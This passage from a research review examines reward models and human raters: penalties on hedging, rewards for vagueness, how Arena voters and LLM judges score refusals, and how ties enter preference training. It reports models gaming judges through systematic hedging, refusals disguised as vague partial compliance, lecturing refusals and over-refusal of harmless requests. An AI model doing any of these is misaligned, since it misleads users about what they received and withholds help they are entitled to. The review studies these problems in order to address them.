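Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced the bias back to raters. They began with the same DeBERTa reward model that Fein and colleagues later tested, using it to score only the openings of replies to questions about countries' capitals. On average, plain openings such as "The answer is" scored 4.03, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. The model therefore marked down expressions of confidence as well as doubt, relative to plain statements.

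Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 points between the plain and hedged openings means the plain one should win 99.7% of the time. This probably overstates the penalty on real responses, because none of these fragments contained an answer. When Fein and colleagues gave the same model complete answers, it penalized hedging least of the five models, although it ranked right and wrong answers no better than chance. Newer reward models, which are much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, mark hedges down more.

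Zhou and colleagues then examined the data used to train the DeBERTa model, which came from three sets of human comparisons and one synthetic set. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct pairings, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with confident phrases. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), so raters did not generally prefer confident wording.

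This would produce a small penalty in a reward model. Under Pukdee and colleagues' formula for independent winners and losers, the score for hedges is ln(4.47/5.02), or −0.12, and the score for their absence is close to zero. A hedged text should therefore win about 47% of its comparisons with unhedged ones. The gap is much smaller than the 2.94 points between correct and wrong answers in the earlier example, but reinforcement learning could still amplify it.

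Even this small gap may reflect differences in correctness rather than raters' dislike of uncertainty. In a separate part of their study, Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models to answer exam questions and state how certain they were. Answers with confident phrases were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers. If hedged answers in the comparison data are also less often correct, a rater who cared only about correctness would reject them more often than plain ones.

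Experiments that deliberately vary the tone come closer to isolating the cause. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to sound either assertive or cautious and uncertain. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of each response from 1 to 5, another flagged errors, and a third rated assertiveness. Assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, and the cautious responses received the lowest scores.

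The crowdworkers also missed more errors in assertive responses, judged against the researchers' own careful annotation. They reported more factual errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. This suggests that raters are less likely to notice errors when the tone is confident, so they accept a larger share of wrong answers as correct. But the cautious instruction told models to write defensively, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Raters who dislike that style may still accept a single "probably" where it is appropriate.

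A hedge can lower a message's rating and still help the reader. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) had 210 people read messages from a worker placing puzzle pieces under instruction. Compared with generic messages, hedged ones lowered perceived correctness from 77.6 to 56.1 out of 100 and reduced the share of wrong moves that people accepted from 78.3% to 36.4%. Only 36% of the placements were right, so the lower ratings were closer to the truth. More detailed messages without hedges had part of the same effect: people accepted 57.1% of wrong moves. They accepted 50.2% in an exploratory version that hedged only when uncertainty passed a threshold.

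Zhou and colleagues found something similar in a trivia game where players earned a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When hedges reliably marked the wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time. Players also relied on plain statements about as often as emphatic ones, nearly 90% of the time. If a model drops its hedges, its answers therefore sound certain to readers even without emphatic wording.

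### Judging correctness is a different task

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found no clear sign that human judges mark down hedged answers. Judges saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. Each model answer came in a plain, an emphatic and a hedged version. Human judges were 87.3% accurate on the plain and emphatic versions and 87.0% accurate on the hedged one. Three people judged each version of 100 answers, so the difference is one judgment out of 300, but a sample of this size could miss a modest effect.

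LLM judges given the same reference answers did much worse. When GPT-4 had answered correctly, adding a hedge lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B as a judge from 95.0% to 47.8%, and that of GPT-4o from 92.7% to 73.7%. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception, with its accuracy rising from 86.5% to 88.5%. In a separate test, Llama 3 70B compared responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its responses. These judges are from 2023 and 2024, but the problem probably remains, given the penalties that Fein and colleagues measured in newer reward models.

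The human result doesn't contradict the findings about raters, because the tasks differ. Someone with a reference answer only has to check whether two names match, so they should ignore any hedge. Someone stating a preference should mark a hedge down slightly if the answer is right and give credit for it if the answer is wrong, but they usually don't have a reference answer to check whether it's right.

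A rater who can't check an answer may treat a hedge such as "I'm not sure" as evidence that the answer is wrong, and a reward model can learn the same pattern from its training data. This inference is reasonable for a single answer if hedged answers are wrong more often, but in training it gives the model more reward for leaving the hedge out. The 87.0% accuracy shows that people can look past a hedge when they know the answer, but not that they do so when choosing between two responses they can't check.

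### Vagueness is not hedging

Reward models don't mark down every form of caution. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that they favour vague answers, which touch on many aspects of a topic without saying anything specific about any of them. For example, a vague answer about the benefits of exercise says that it supports health and enhances well-being, while a specific one might explain how it reduces visceral fat and thereby the risk of diabetes.

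Hedging and vagueness both lower the risk of being caught in an error, but a hedged answer can still be informative. "He was probably a schoolmaster in Lancashire" makes a specific claim and indicates how far readers can rely on it. A historian could check the claim, and over many such answers one could check whether claims marked "probably" are true about as often as the word implies. "These were formative years that shaped his later work" expresses no doubt, but it gives readers little to rely on, and hardly any evidence could prove it wrong.

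To isolate vagueness, the team had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing, in a broader style. GPT-4o then made the results specific again, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. Four reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. LLM judges had a similar bias. The evidence on human preferences is limited, since the questions needed expertise and three of the researchers made the judgments themselves.

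Their remedy resembles PPO-M. They rewrote the rejected responses to make them vague, left the preferred responses unchanged, and fine-tuned the reward models on 1,000 such pairs. The models' disagreement with the human majority on vagueness fell by 22.8 points, and their RewardBench scores barely changed.

If reward models penalize hedges and reward vagueness, a model unsure whether Shakespeare taught in Lancashire would lose reward for saying "probably" and gain it for referring only to his "formative years". The findings on hedging and vagueness come from different generations of reward models, and neither study compared hedged answers with vague ones, so this prediction still needs testing.

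Too much hedging can also leave an answer close to vague. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, penalizes excess hedging because a model can game its LLM judge by hedging systematically. Longer captions are allowed more uncertain phrases, and each phrase over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it by 39%. The penalty discourages a model from attaching "possibly" to everything, but it applies to warranted and evasive hedges alike because it only counts them.

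The rubric in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tells LLM judges to assess whether a response's confidence fits its correctness. It places an answer that identifies its possible mistakes above one that expresses doubt without saying what is in doubt.

### Raters, reward models and the format

None of these studies measures how much of the penalty comes from each source. Doing so would require showing raters the same hedged and plain answers, without a reference answer, and then training a reward model on their votes. On the available evidence, reward models appear to be the largest source. The chosen and rejected texts that Zhou and colleagues counted imply a penalty of about 0.12 points, part of which may reflect weaker answers. The penalties in current reward models are large enough to reverse the ranking of right and wrong answers in a net 23% of pairs. The two figures aren't strictly comparable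 because these models were trained on different data, but the difference is large.

Bharadwaj and colleagues offer more direct evidence that reward models magnify patterns in human data. Across five features, including vagueness, length and flattery, the presence of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human preferences on average (−0.12), but positively with a reward model's (+0.36).

Raters are part of the reason uncertain answers get marked down, though how much they contribute is uncertain. Hosking and colleagues make a good case that a confident tone leads people to overlook errors. Neither a better reward model nor a different rating form would correct the votes of raters who missed errors for this reason.

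The comparison format appears to be the smallest direct source of the penalty for uncertainty. Hosking and colleagues' raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5 and still favoured assertive ones. Neither format reliably prevented the penalty among LLM judges. When correct answers were hedged, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o lost more accuracy judging one of GPT-4's answers by itself than choosing between two answers, while the other three judges lost more when choosing. PPO-M and the remedy for vagueness both work by adding ordinary comparison pairs, so labelling a winner and a loser is enough to teach a reward model when confidence is appropriate.

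The format can indirectly lead a reward model to mark down uncertainty. Votes come without reasons, so if raters vote against many answers that are both weak and hedged, the model can fit those votes by penalizing the hedge. Preventing this requires pairs that give the same answer with different hedging, which ordinary sampling seldom produces.

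## Do raters mark down refusals, even justified ones?

A refusal should lose to a good answer whenever the request was harmless, so raters who mark refusals down may be judging well. They show a bias only if refusals also lose when refusing was right, such as when a user asks how to get into a neighbour's phone and raters prefer a response that explains how.

### What Arena's voters chose

The largest body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a voting site now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models, and picks one or declares a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. It included only conversations with a single prompt, so that follow-up questions couldn't affect the vote.

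Pasch searched for phrases that often signal a refusal, such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", and labelled 3,500 responses from the matching pairs by hand. A classifier trained on those labels then sorted every response in the dataset into five types. In an ethical refusal, the model declines on grounds such as safety, law or decency. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks the information or the ability, so this type includes abstentions. In ethical and technical disclaimers, the model raises the same concerns but still attempts the task. Everything else counts as a normal answer. A response that declined the task counted as a refusal even if it suggested an alternative, and one that gave both ethical and technical reasons counted as ethical.

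The classifier agreed with the hand labels on 88% of the responses held out from its training. Its errors probably make the types look more alike than they are, by mixing some normal answers in with the refusals.

| Type of response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
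| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals lost more than six times as often as they won, and many of their wins came against responses that also declined or added a disclaimer. They won only 4% of the time against a normal answer, while technical refusals won 13%. Ties are harder to interpret because a tie in this dataset can mean two good responses or two bad ones, and many of the tied pairs probably consist of two refusals.

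Weaker models might refuse more often and also lose for other reasons. Pasch therefore controlled for which models were competing, how long their responses were and what type of response the opponent gave. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21.

The figure for technical refusals is weak evidence about abstentions. A model asked for the price of gold may correctly respond that it has no access to live data. Raters should prefer that response to an invented price, but not to a correct one. Nobody checked which answers were right, so the votes don't show how often raters preferred an error to an honest abstention.

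### How much of the penalty is deserved?

To find out whether voters objected to all refusals or only to needless ones, Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags content such as hate, violence and illegal activity. The filter did not flag 70% of them, and many of these were light-hearted jokes or requests for help with cheating in a video game. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of the time and lost 55%. If most of these prompts were as harmless as they look, much of the overall penalty for refusing is deserved, because voters were marking down over-refusal.

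On the flagged prompts, refusals won 11% of the time, lost 43% and tied 45%. Excluding ties, they lost about four to one, compared with eight to one on unflagged prompts. Voters took the request into account but still preferred the other response.

A model learns to refuse a dangerous request only if the refusal scores higher than the answer, so a smaller penalty for refusing isn't enough. If developers dropped the ties, as InstructGPT's team did, the Bradley–Terry formula would put a refusal about 1.4 points below its average opponent on flagged prompts and 2.1 points below on the others. A model trained on these votes alone would therefore learn to comply with both kinds of request.

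Refusals did somewhat better on the most clear-cut topics. They won 17% of the time on prompts flagged for hate and 15% on those flagged for illegal activity, but lost more than twice as often as they won. These breakdowns may be unreliable, because only 41 refusals concerned hate and the published table repeats the same three percentages for two different pairs of categories, which may be an error.

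The split is good evidence of bias, but not proof. The filter responds to the subject of a prompt, so it can flag a murder in a detective story and miss a politely worded request for something harmful. The winning response may also have been safe. If someone asks how to pick a lock, a model can explain how locks work and suggest calling a locksmith, and that should beat "I can't help with that." On the other hand, the 11% includes pairs in which both models refused, so refusals probably beat actual answers to flagged prompts less than 11% of the time.

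### What better wording can do

Among ethical refusals, a one-standard-deviation increase in length went with a 9-point higher win rate. Length made no clear difference for technical refusals. Pasch also measured how close each refusal was in meaning to the prompt, as a sign that it addressed the request and was not a stock phrase. A one-standard-deviation increase in closeness went with a win rate 1.6 points higher for ethical refusals and 2.5 points higher for technical ones. These are correlations, and the prompts that draw long refusals may differ from those that draw short ones.

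In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the wording themselves. They recruited 480 people in the United States and gave each eight questions to put to a chatbot, along with a motive for asking. The chatbot's responses were prewritten and came in five kinds. Participants rated each response by itself on several scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the average rating for a full answer, then how far each kind of refusal fell below it.

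| Response | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 |
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 |
| Refusal with related information | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 |

Explaining a refusal and offering related information each recovered less than a quarter of the satisfaction that a direct refusal lost. Partial compliance, where the chatbot gives general information on the topic but leaves out anything specific enough to act on, recovered more than half. Zheng and colleagues recommend it as a way to keep users both safe and satisfied.

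However, their partial compliance also conceals the refusal. The instructions for writing these responses called for text that looked cooperative but was deliberately vague, with no statement that anything was missing. Participants rated it about as transparent as a refusal that gave its reasons, because they couldn't see the omission. The closest honest equivalent openly declined before offering related information, and its satisfaction rating was 1.3 points lower. Training a model on these ratings would reward it for hiding its refusals.

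Five reward models and GPT-4o, used as a judge, ranked refusals differently from the participants. They often ranked partial compliance below every other kind of refusal, and several ranked direct refusals first when the prompt included a malicious motive. Here, the scorers favoured openness more than the participants did, but they may have been responding to familiar refusal phrases rather than to honesty.

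### Replacing users with LLM judges

Developers increasingly use LLM judges because human votes are slow and expensive to collect. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Arena pairs. The table shows how much each type of refusal changed the chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Type of response | Arena users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
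|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | −32 | −12 | −23 |
| Technical refusal | −20 | −20 | −29 |

The estimate for users is 32 points here and 37 in the earlier paper, probably because this analysis doesn't control for which model wrote the response. Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both LLM judges penalised technical refusals more. The unadjusted win rates for ethical refusals differ even more, at 8% with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama. The LLM judges' rates are higher partly because they seldom declare ties. Counting losses per win avoids most of this problem. Ethical refusals lost 6.4 times per win with users, 1.6 times with GPT-4o and 2.1 times with Llama.

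Pasch suggests that LLM judges treat a refusal as a sign of quality because developers train them to value safe behaviour. Pasch did not test this explanation and takes no position on whether the users or the LLM judges were right.

Both judges still marked refusals down. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a stronger preference for compliance. They took prompts from a collection about harmful requests and selected response pairs on which human annotators had disagreed. Where one response complied and the other refused, an LLM judge chose the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. They also examined 50 especially divisive prompts from WildBench, a test that uses an LLM judge to score models. On 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time.

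The two findings are compatible because they compare LLM judges with different groups of people. Pasch compared them with the people who wrote the prompts, who strongly preferred answers. Zhang and colleagues compared them with annotators who read other people's prompts, and selected cases where those annotators disagreed. An LLM judge can rate refusals more favorably than the prompt writers did and less favorably than the annotators did.

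Replacing users with a judge that scores refusals higher can turn one error into the opposite one. If raters dislike all refusals, they will mark down justified ones along with needless ones, and a model trained on their votes will comply with too many dangerous requests. But a model trained on the verdicts of a judge that favors all refusals will turn away harmless requests. Training needs a judge that better distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones, and a higher average score for refusals doesn't show that a judge can do this.

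Pasch's win rates can't show whether GPT-4o considered the prompt when judging refusals. About 30% of the ethical refusals were responses to flagged prompts, and GPT-4o picked the refusal 31% of the time. A judge would produce that figure if it sided with nearly every refusal of a flagged prompt and almost no others, or if it ignored the prompt and let three refusals in ten win.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on users' follow-up messages in real chatbot conversations instead of on pairwise comparisons. An LLM read each follow-up message and classified how satisfied the user seemed with the previous response. The team noticed that users often complained when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request, so they had the LLM look for complaints about valid refusals and correct the labels. It changed about 572 labels in a dataset of some 186,000.

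With the corrections, their smaller reward model scored the refusal higher in 90.4% of test pairs where refusing was right, up from 28.5% without them. But on pairs where the request was harmless and answering was right, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. In a version of the dataset without some of the positive examples, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 68.3% on the first kind of pair and fell from 95.5% to 77.5% on the second. The corrections applied only to refusals that the LLM classified as valid, but the reward model apparently learned to score refusals higher in general. It still improved on balance, because it gained more on dangerous requests than it lost on harmless ones. How much that matters depends on how many of each a deployed model receives, and most requests are harmless.

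LLM judges also influence how models refuse. When Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of refusals, the judge favoured those that urged the user to seek professional help, by 77% to 12%, and those that criticised the request or the user's values, by 65% to 25%. Refusals with a plain statement that the model couldn't comply lost 71% of the time, so a model trained on these verdicts would learn to lecture people instead.

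### What people do after a refusal

People lose nothing by voting on a research site, so their votes may exaggerate how much they mind a refusal. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) instead measured whether users in two large collections of chatbot conversations sent another message after the model's first response.

People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model does, so comparing all refused users with all others would overstate the effect of refusals. For Koala, an early open model, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the estimated effect of the refusal itself was 3 points.

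Kireyev's method relies on the randomness in how models generate text. The same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and comply with a nearly identical prompt in another. In one case, Vicuna-13b received the same request for a violent speech by a gangster from two people. It refused one of them, who left, and complied with the other, who carried on. The study estimates

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1],

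where T = 1 marks the conversations in which the model refused, Y(1) is whether the user continues after a refusal, and Y(0) is whether the same user would have continued after an answer. Nobody can observe both for one person. Kireyev estimated the missing outcome from conversations with similar prompts and similar risk scores, giving more weight to answered prompts that the model was likely to refuse.

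Kireyev examined 15 models, some of them on more than one pool of conversations. Thirteen of these pairings of model and pool had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and it shrank to 13.4 and then 9.8 points in two later versions. The drop also depended on the users. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in a sample with many more risky prompts.

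Wording may matter too. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the penalty was 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones. This fits Pasch's finding on length, although Kireyev did not assign the wording at random either.

The main threat to these estimates is a factor, such as a particular style of jailbreak, that affects both refusal and departure but isn't captured by the prompt's content and risk score. To overturn the result in six of the 13 cases, such a factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal. The results in the other seven are less secure.

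Whether the user continues is also a poor measure of whether the refusal was right. Someone who asks for help with a crime counts as a loss if they leave after the refusal, but as engaged if they keep trying to get round it. The estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo on risky prompts was positive, at 8.2 points, though its margin of error includes zero. Kireyev found that 78% of the non-empty messages those users sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. A company that trained its model to keep people talking would reward it for responses that have little to do with safety.

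A developer whose models refuse more than its rivals' may lose customers as well as votes. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to model two linked choices: whether to make a risky request, and which model gives the best response once the user allows for refusals. They found that proprietary models gave better responses and held a larger share of the market but refused more, so lower-quality open-source models could compete for users with risky requests. They estimated that requiring every developer to follow the same moderation policy could increase the proprietary models' share. The analysis also implies that users who encounter refusals are not a random sample, because they chose to make the requests that models refuse.

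### Do the older results still hold?

Most of this evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced. Pasch's votes date from before 2025, and many of Kireyev's conversations took place in 2023 and 2024. The newest model in Kireyev's main results, GPT-4.1 mini, showed almost no loss (0.2 points), but one small model isn't enough to establish a trend.

Refusals have also changed. Pasch describes many refusals in the Arena data as formulaic. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and studied how they declined. Most models justified their refusals by calling the request harmful, illegal or wrong, and softened them mainly by offering or providing a safer alternative.

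The effect on votes could go either way. Extra length and relevant detail were associated with higher win rates in Pasch's data, but the participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment gave little credit for related information. A moral reason may also annoy the person who asked. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) analysed Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 and found that users strongly disliked responses with a negative or tentative tone. That study doesn't separate refusals from other responses, so it is only indirect evidence. Repeating Pasch's analysis on votes about current models would be more informative, especially if it compared refusals of flagged prompts with answers to them.

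### Is the person who asked the right judge?

On Arena, the person who votes on a refusal is the one who made the request. This is an advantage in judging most responses, because requesters know their own circumstances and intentions. For example, someone whose joke a model refused to finish knows that it was a joke. Requesters are therefore well placed to recognise over-refusal, which seems to account for much of the penalty in Pasch's data.

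Raters are badly placed to recognise a justified refusal. An answer benefits the person who asked, while much of the harm may fall on someone else. If a model explains how to get into a neighbour's phone, the neighbour doesn't rate the response. Even a requester who means no harm sees only their own conversation, whereas a developer has to choose a response for everyone who might send the same words. As Pasch notes, refusals that users dislike may still protect children or meet a legal duty.

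Zheng and colleagues tested whether people judge a chatbot's responses differently when their own purpose is bad. Some participants imagined asking how to make fire without matches because they were preparing for a camping trip, while others imagined wanting to destroy evidence of a crime. The motive had almost no effect on how ethically appropriate they found the responses. In one analysis, participants with a malicious motive even reacted more negatively to refusals than those with a harmless one. But the motives were imagined, and the questions looked harmless without them. A participant could reasonably think that a chatbot should explain how to light a fire because it can't know the user's motive. The experiment therefore shows little about requests that are clearly dangerous whatever the motive.

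A developer can instead ask people with no stake in the answer. InstructGPT's paid annotators judged responses to prompts that other people had written, and such annotators can be given a written policy on what to refuse. This removes the conflict of interest, but annotators still disagree. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged every pair, and found that their preferences clearly conflicted on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. In a hand-checked sample from the first, a fifth of the conflicts involved a choice between two ways of refusing, and a twentieth involved a choice between refusing and complying.

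Developers often discard this disagreement before training by keeping only the majority's choice. If three of four annotators prefer an answer and the fourth considers it dangerous, the dataset records the answer as "chosen". A developer might reasonably want the model to refuse whenever any annotator sees a danger, but can't apply that policy from the label alone because it omits the fourth annotator's objection.

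Keeping every vote did not fix the problem by itself. Evenly split votes should lead to equal scores, but the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained gave scores about as far apart on divisive pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. They tested whether small score gaps could identify the divisive pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on all the votes in the first dataset scored 0.44. They then built a reward model that predicts both an average score for each response and a spread around it, so it can represent a response that some people like and others reject. This model scored 0.62 and predicted individual preferences about as accurately as before.

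A different rating form would probably do little to change how requesters judge refusals. Zheng and colleagues' participants rated one response at a time and still marked refusals down. The users in Peng and colleagues' data filled in no form, yet a reward model trained on their complaints scored justified refusals below harmful answers. Both groups could express their judgment well enough, and they wanted an answer.

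What raters are asked appears to matter more than whether they compare pairs or give ratings. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a direct refusal lost 3.45 points when people rated their satisfaction but 2.36 when they rated whether the response was ethically appropriate. A refusal with an explanation lost 2.68 points on satisfaction and 1.45 on appropriateness. People can evidently dislike a response and still partly accept that it was appropriate. If a form asks only which response is better, raters have to decide how much weight to give satisfaction and appropriateness. Developers could still use pairs but ask separately which response is more helpful and which is more appropriate.

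## Does letting raters declare a tie help?

Adding a button for declaring a tie is a smaller change to the rating form. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training can count a tie as half a win for each response, as in the 2017 experiments, but the formula covers only wins and losses, so it can't predict how often raters will declare a tie. Two older extensions of the formula can predict this.

### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

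The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper argued in 1967 that judges can't perceive very small differences. In their model, a response wins only if its perceived advantage exceeds a threshold α, and anything less produces a tie. If d is the score gap r(A) − r(B), then

P(A over B) = σ(d − α),

P(B over A) = σ(−d − α),

and the remaining probability belongs to the tie.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a different requirement. Among the judgments that name a winner, the odds of A beating B should stay at e^d, as in Bradley–Terry. Davidson also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which gives

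P(A over B) = e^(d/2) / [e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν],

P(tie) = 2ν / [e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν].

The extra parameter, α or ν, sets how readily raters declare ties. At zero, both models reduce to Bradley–Terry. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses α = ln 3 (about 1.10) and ν = 1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. With those values, the models predict the following outcomes (rounded).

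| A's lead in score | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | Rao–Kupper | 48% | 42% | 11% |
| 1 | Davidson | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| 3 | Rao–Kupper | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| 3 | Davidson | 67% | 30% | 3% |

Both formulas use only the gap between the two scores. If two careful accounts of Shakespeare's lost years each score 5, they have a 50% chance of a tie, and so do two fabricated accounts that each score −5. Training on a tie therefore moves the two scores closer together without indicating whether they should be high or low. Raters can record that only if the form has a separate option, such as "both are bad".

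The gap is also a poor guide to real ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted both models to votes from Chatbot Arena, giving each chatbot one score. With a single tie parameter for all pairs, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the parameter vary by pair reduced these errors by two orders of magnitude. Extra parameters always improve the fit somewhat, but such a large improvement suggests that ties depend on more than the gap in scores.

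### When raters have to pick a winner

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens if raters follow the Rao–Kupper model but the form has no tie button. They assumed that a rater who sees no difference picks at random, so each response receives half of the missing ties. A Bradley–Terry model then learns from the rate

P(A over B) + ½ P(tie).

With α = ln 3, a response with a true lead of one point wins 68% of these forced choices, which gives a learned gap of 0.77. A true lead of three points gives a learned gap of 2.54. The responses stay in the same order, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.51 points, but small gaps shrink proportionally more.

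This distortion barely affects when a model should abstain. Suppose the true gaps are the ones in the earlier example, with a correct answer 2.20 points above an abstention and the abstention 0.85 above a wrong answer. Forcing raters to choose within each pair would shrink the estimated gaps to 1.79 and 0.65, lowering the break-even confidence from 28% to 27%.

The assumption that raters pick at random matters more. Suppose 40% of raters see no difference between a plain answer and a hedged one, and the rest split evenly. With a tie button, the two answers get equal scores. Without one, if 60% of the undecided raters choose the plain answer, it wins 54% of the time and scores 0.16 points higher. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that lead would multiply the odds against the hedged answer by about 3,000 under the ideal policy. A tie button would remove this kind of bias because raters with only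 a faint leaning would no longer have to choose an answer.

Automated pipelines also turn ties into preferences. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, give an example from a widely used version of UltraFeedback. Two answers correctly describe Ninette de Valois as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 scored both at 8.5. The dataset still labels one of them, which ends with "Confidence: 95%", as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Arbitrary labels like these cancel out over many pairs if they are random, but training will reinforce any feature of the text that the tie-breaking procedure favours.

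Liu and colleagues had no human-labelled ties, so they asked two LLMs whether the responses in each pair of an Anthropic dataset were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 70B judged 847 to be ties and Qwen2 72B judged 3,553, so the threshold for a tie evidently depends on the judge. Models trained with the tie formula beat models trained with ordinary DPO more often as the share of ties in the data rose, although the advantage was smaller with Qwen's labels.

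### Putting ties into training

Developers often discard close pairs before DPO. Chen and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 team, which left out pairs of similar responses. Chen's group tested whether such pairs are useful for Chinese–English and French–English translation and for summarizing Reddit posts.

For translation, a model translated each sentence 32 times, and an automatic metric scored the results against a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. For the summaries, the team trained a model with ordinary DPO and treated the pair with the smallest score gap for each prompt as a tie.

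Adding ties to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better response marked as the winner, made the trained models worse than using clear pairs alone. With either tie model in place of Bradley–Terry, the models translated and summarized about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to their starting point.

They also made the models less decisive about close pairs. In one comparison on unseen translations, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs recognised 87% of the clear preferences but only 33% of the ties. The Rao–Kupper version recognised 75% and 72%. For the tied pairs, the standard deviation of the score gap was 13.2 points with ordinary DPO and 1.3 with Rao–Kupper. A gap of 13 points implies near certainty about which translation is better, even though the two are almost equally good. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video,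 also reports that ordinary Bradley–Terry training often gives tied pairs sizeable gaps, while a loss that includes ties keeps the gaps near zero.

Guo and colleagues tested a Rao–Kupper loss on chat responses, using sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which up to 30% were ties. It predicted preferences better than DPO with both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. But it also did better on data without ties, where it differs from DPO only in requiring the winning response to lead by a margin. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the margin and not from the ties.

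Letting raters declare a tie doesn't make a model much more likely to abstain. As Chen and colleagues explain, if two responses are truly tied, the ideal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the starting model. Suppose a model names Shakespeare's first pet a million times for every time it responds "I don't know". If raters declare those two responses tied, the ideal policy keeps the ratio at a million to one.

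### Ties as a cure for irrelevant habits

Ties can also be used to reduce a model's reliance on features, such as length, that happen to accompany good responses. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies why this reliance develops and proposes tie training, which adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in such a feature and picks the winner of each pair at random. The feature doesn't predict the winner in those pairs, so training on them weakens the model's reliance on it. Tie training works with the ordinary DPO loss, so it needs no new formula for ties.

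Some ties are more useful than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show that a tie changes the model in proportion to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the model's current scores for the two responses. If the scores are already equal, the tie changes nothing. They therefore selected the ties with the largest gaps and compared them with random ties.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on pairs in which the safe response was always the better one and usually contained more emojis. In the test pairs, the safe response usually contained fewer. Each tie paired a safe response with the same text stripped of its emojis. With 500 ties selected by gap, the model preferred the safe response in 68.4% of test pairs, compared with 59.3% for 500 random ties. In a similar task about recommending hotels, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%.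 In both artificial tasks, the researchers knew exactly which feature was irrelevant and could construct ties to match. The experiments did not address how to construct reliable ties from natural data.

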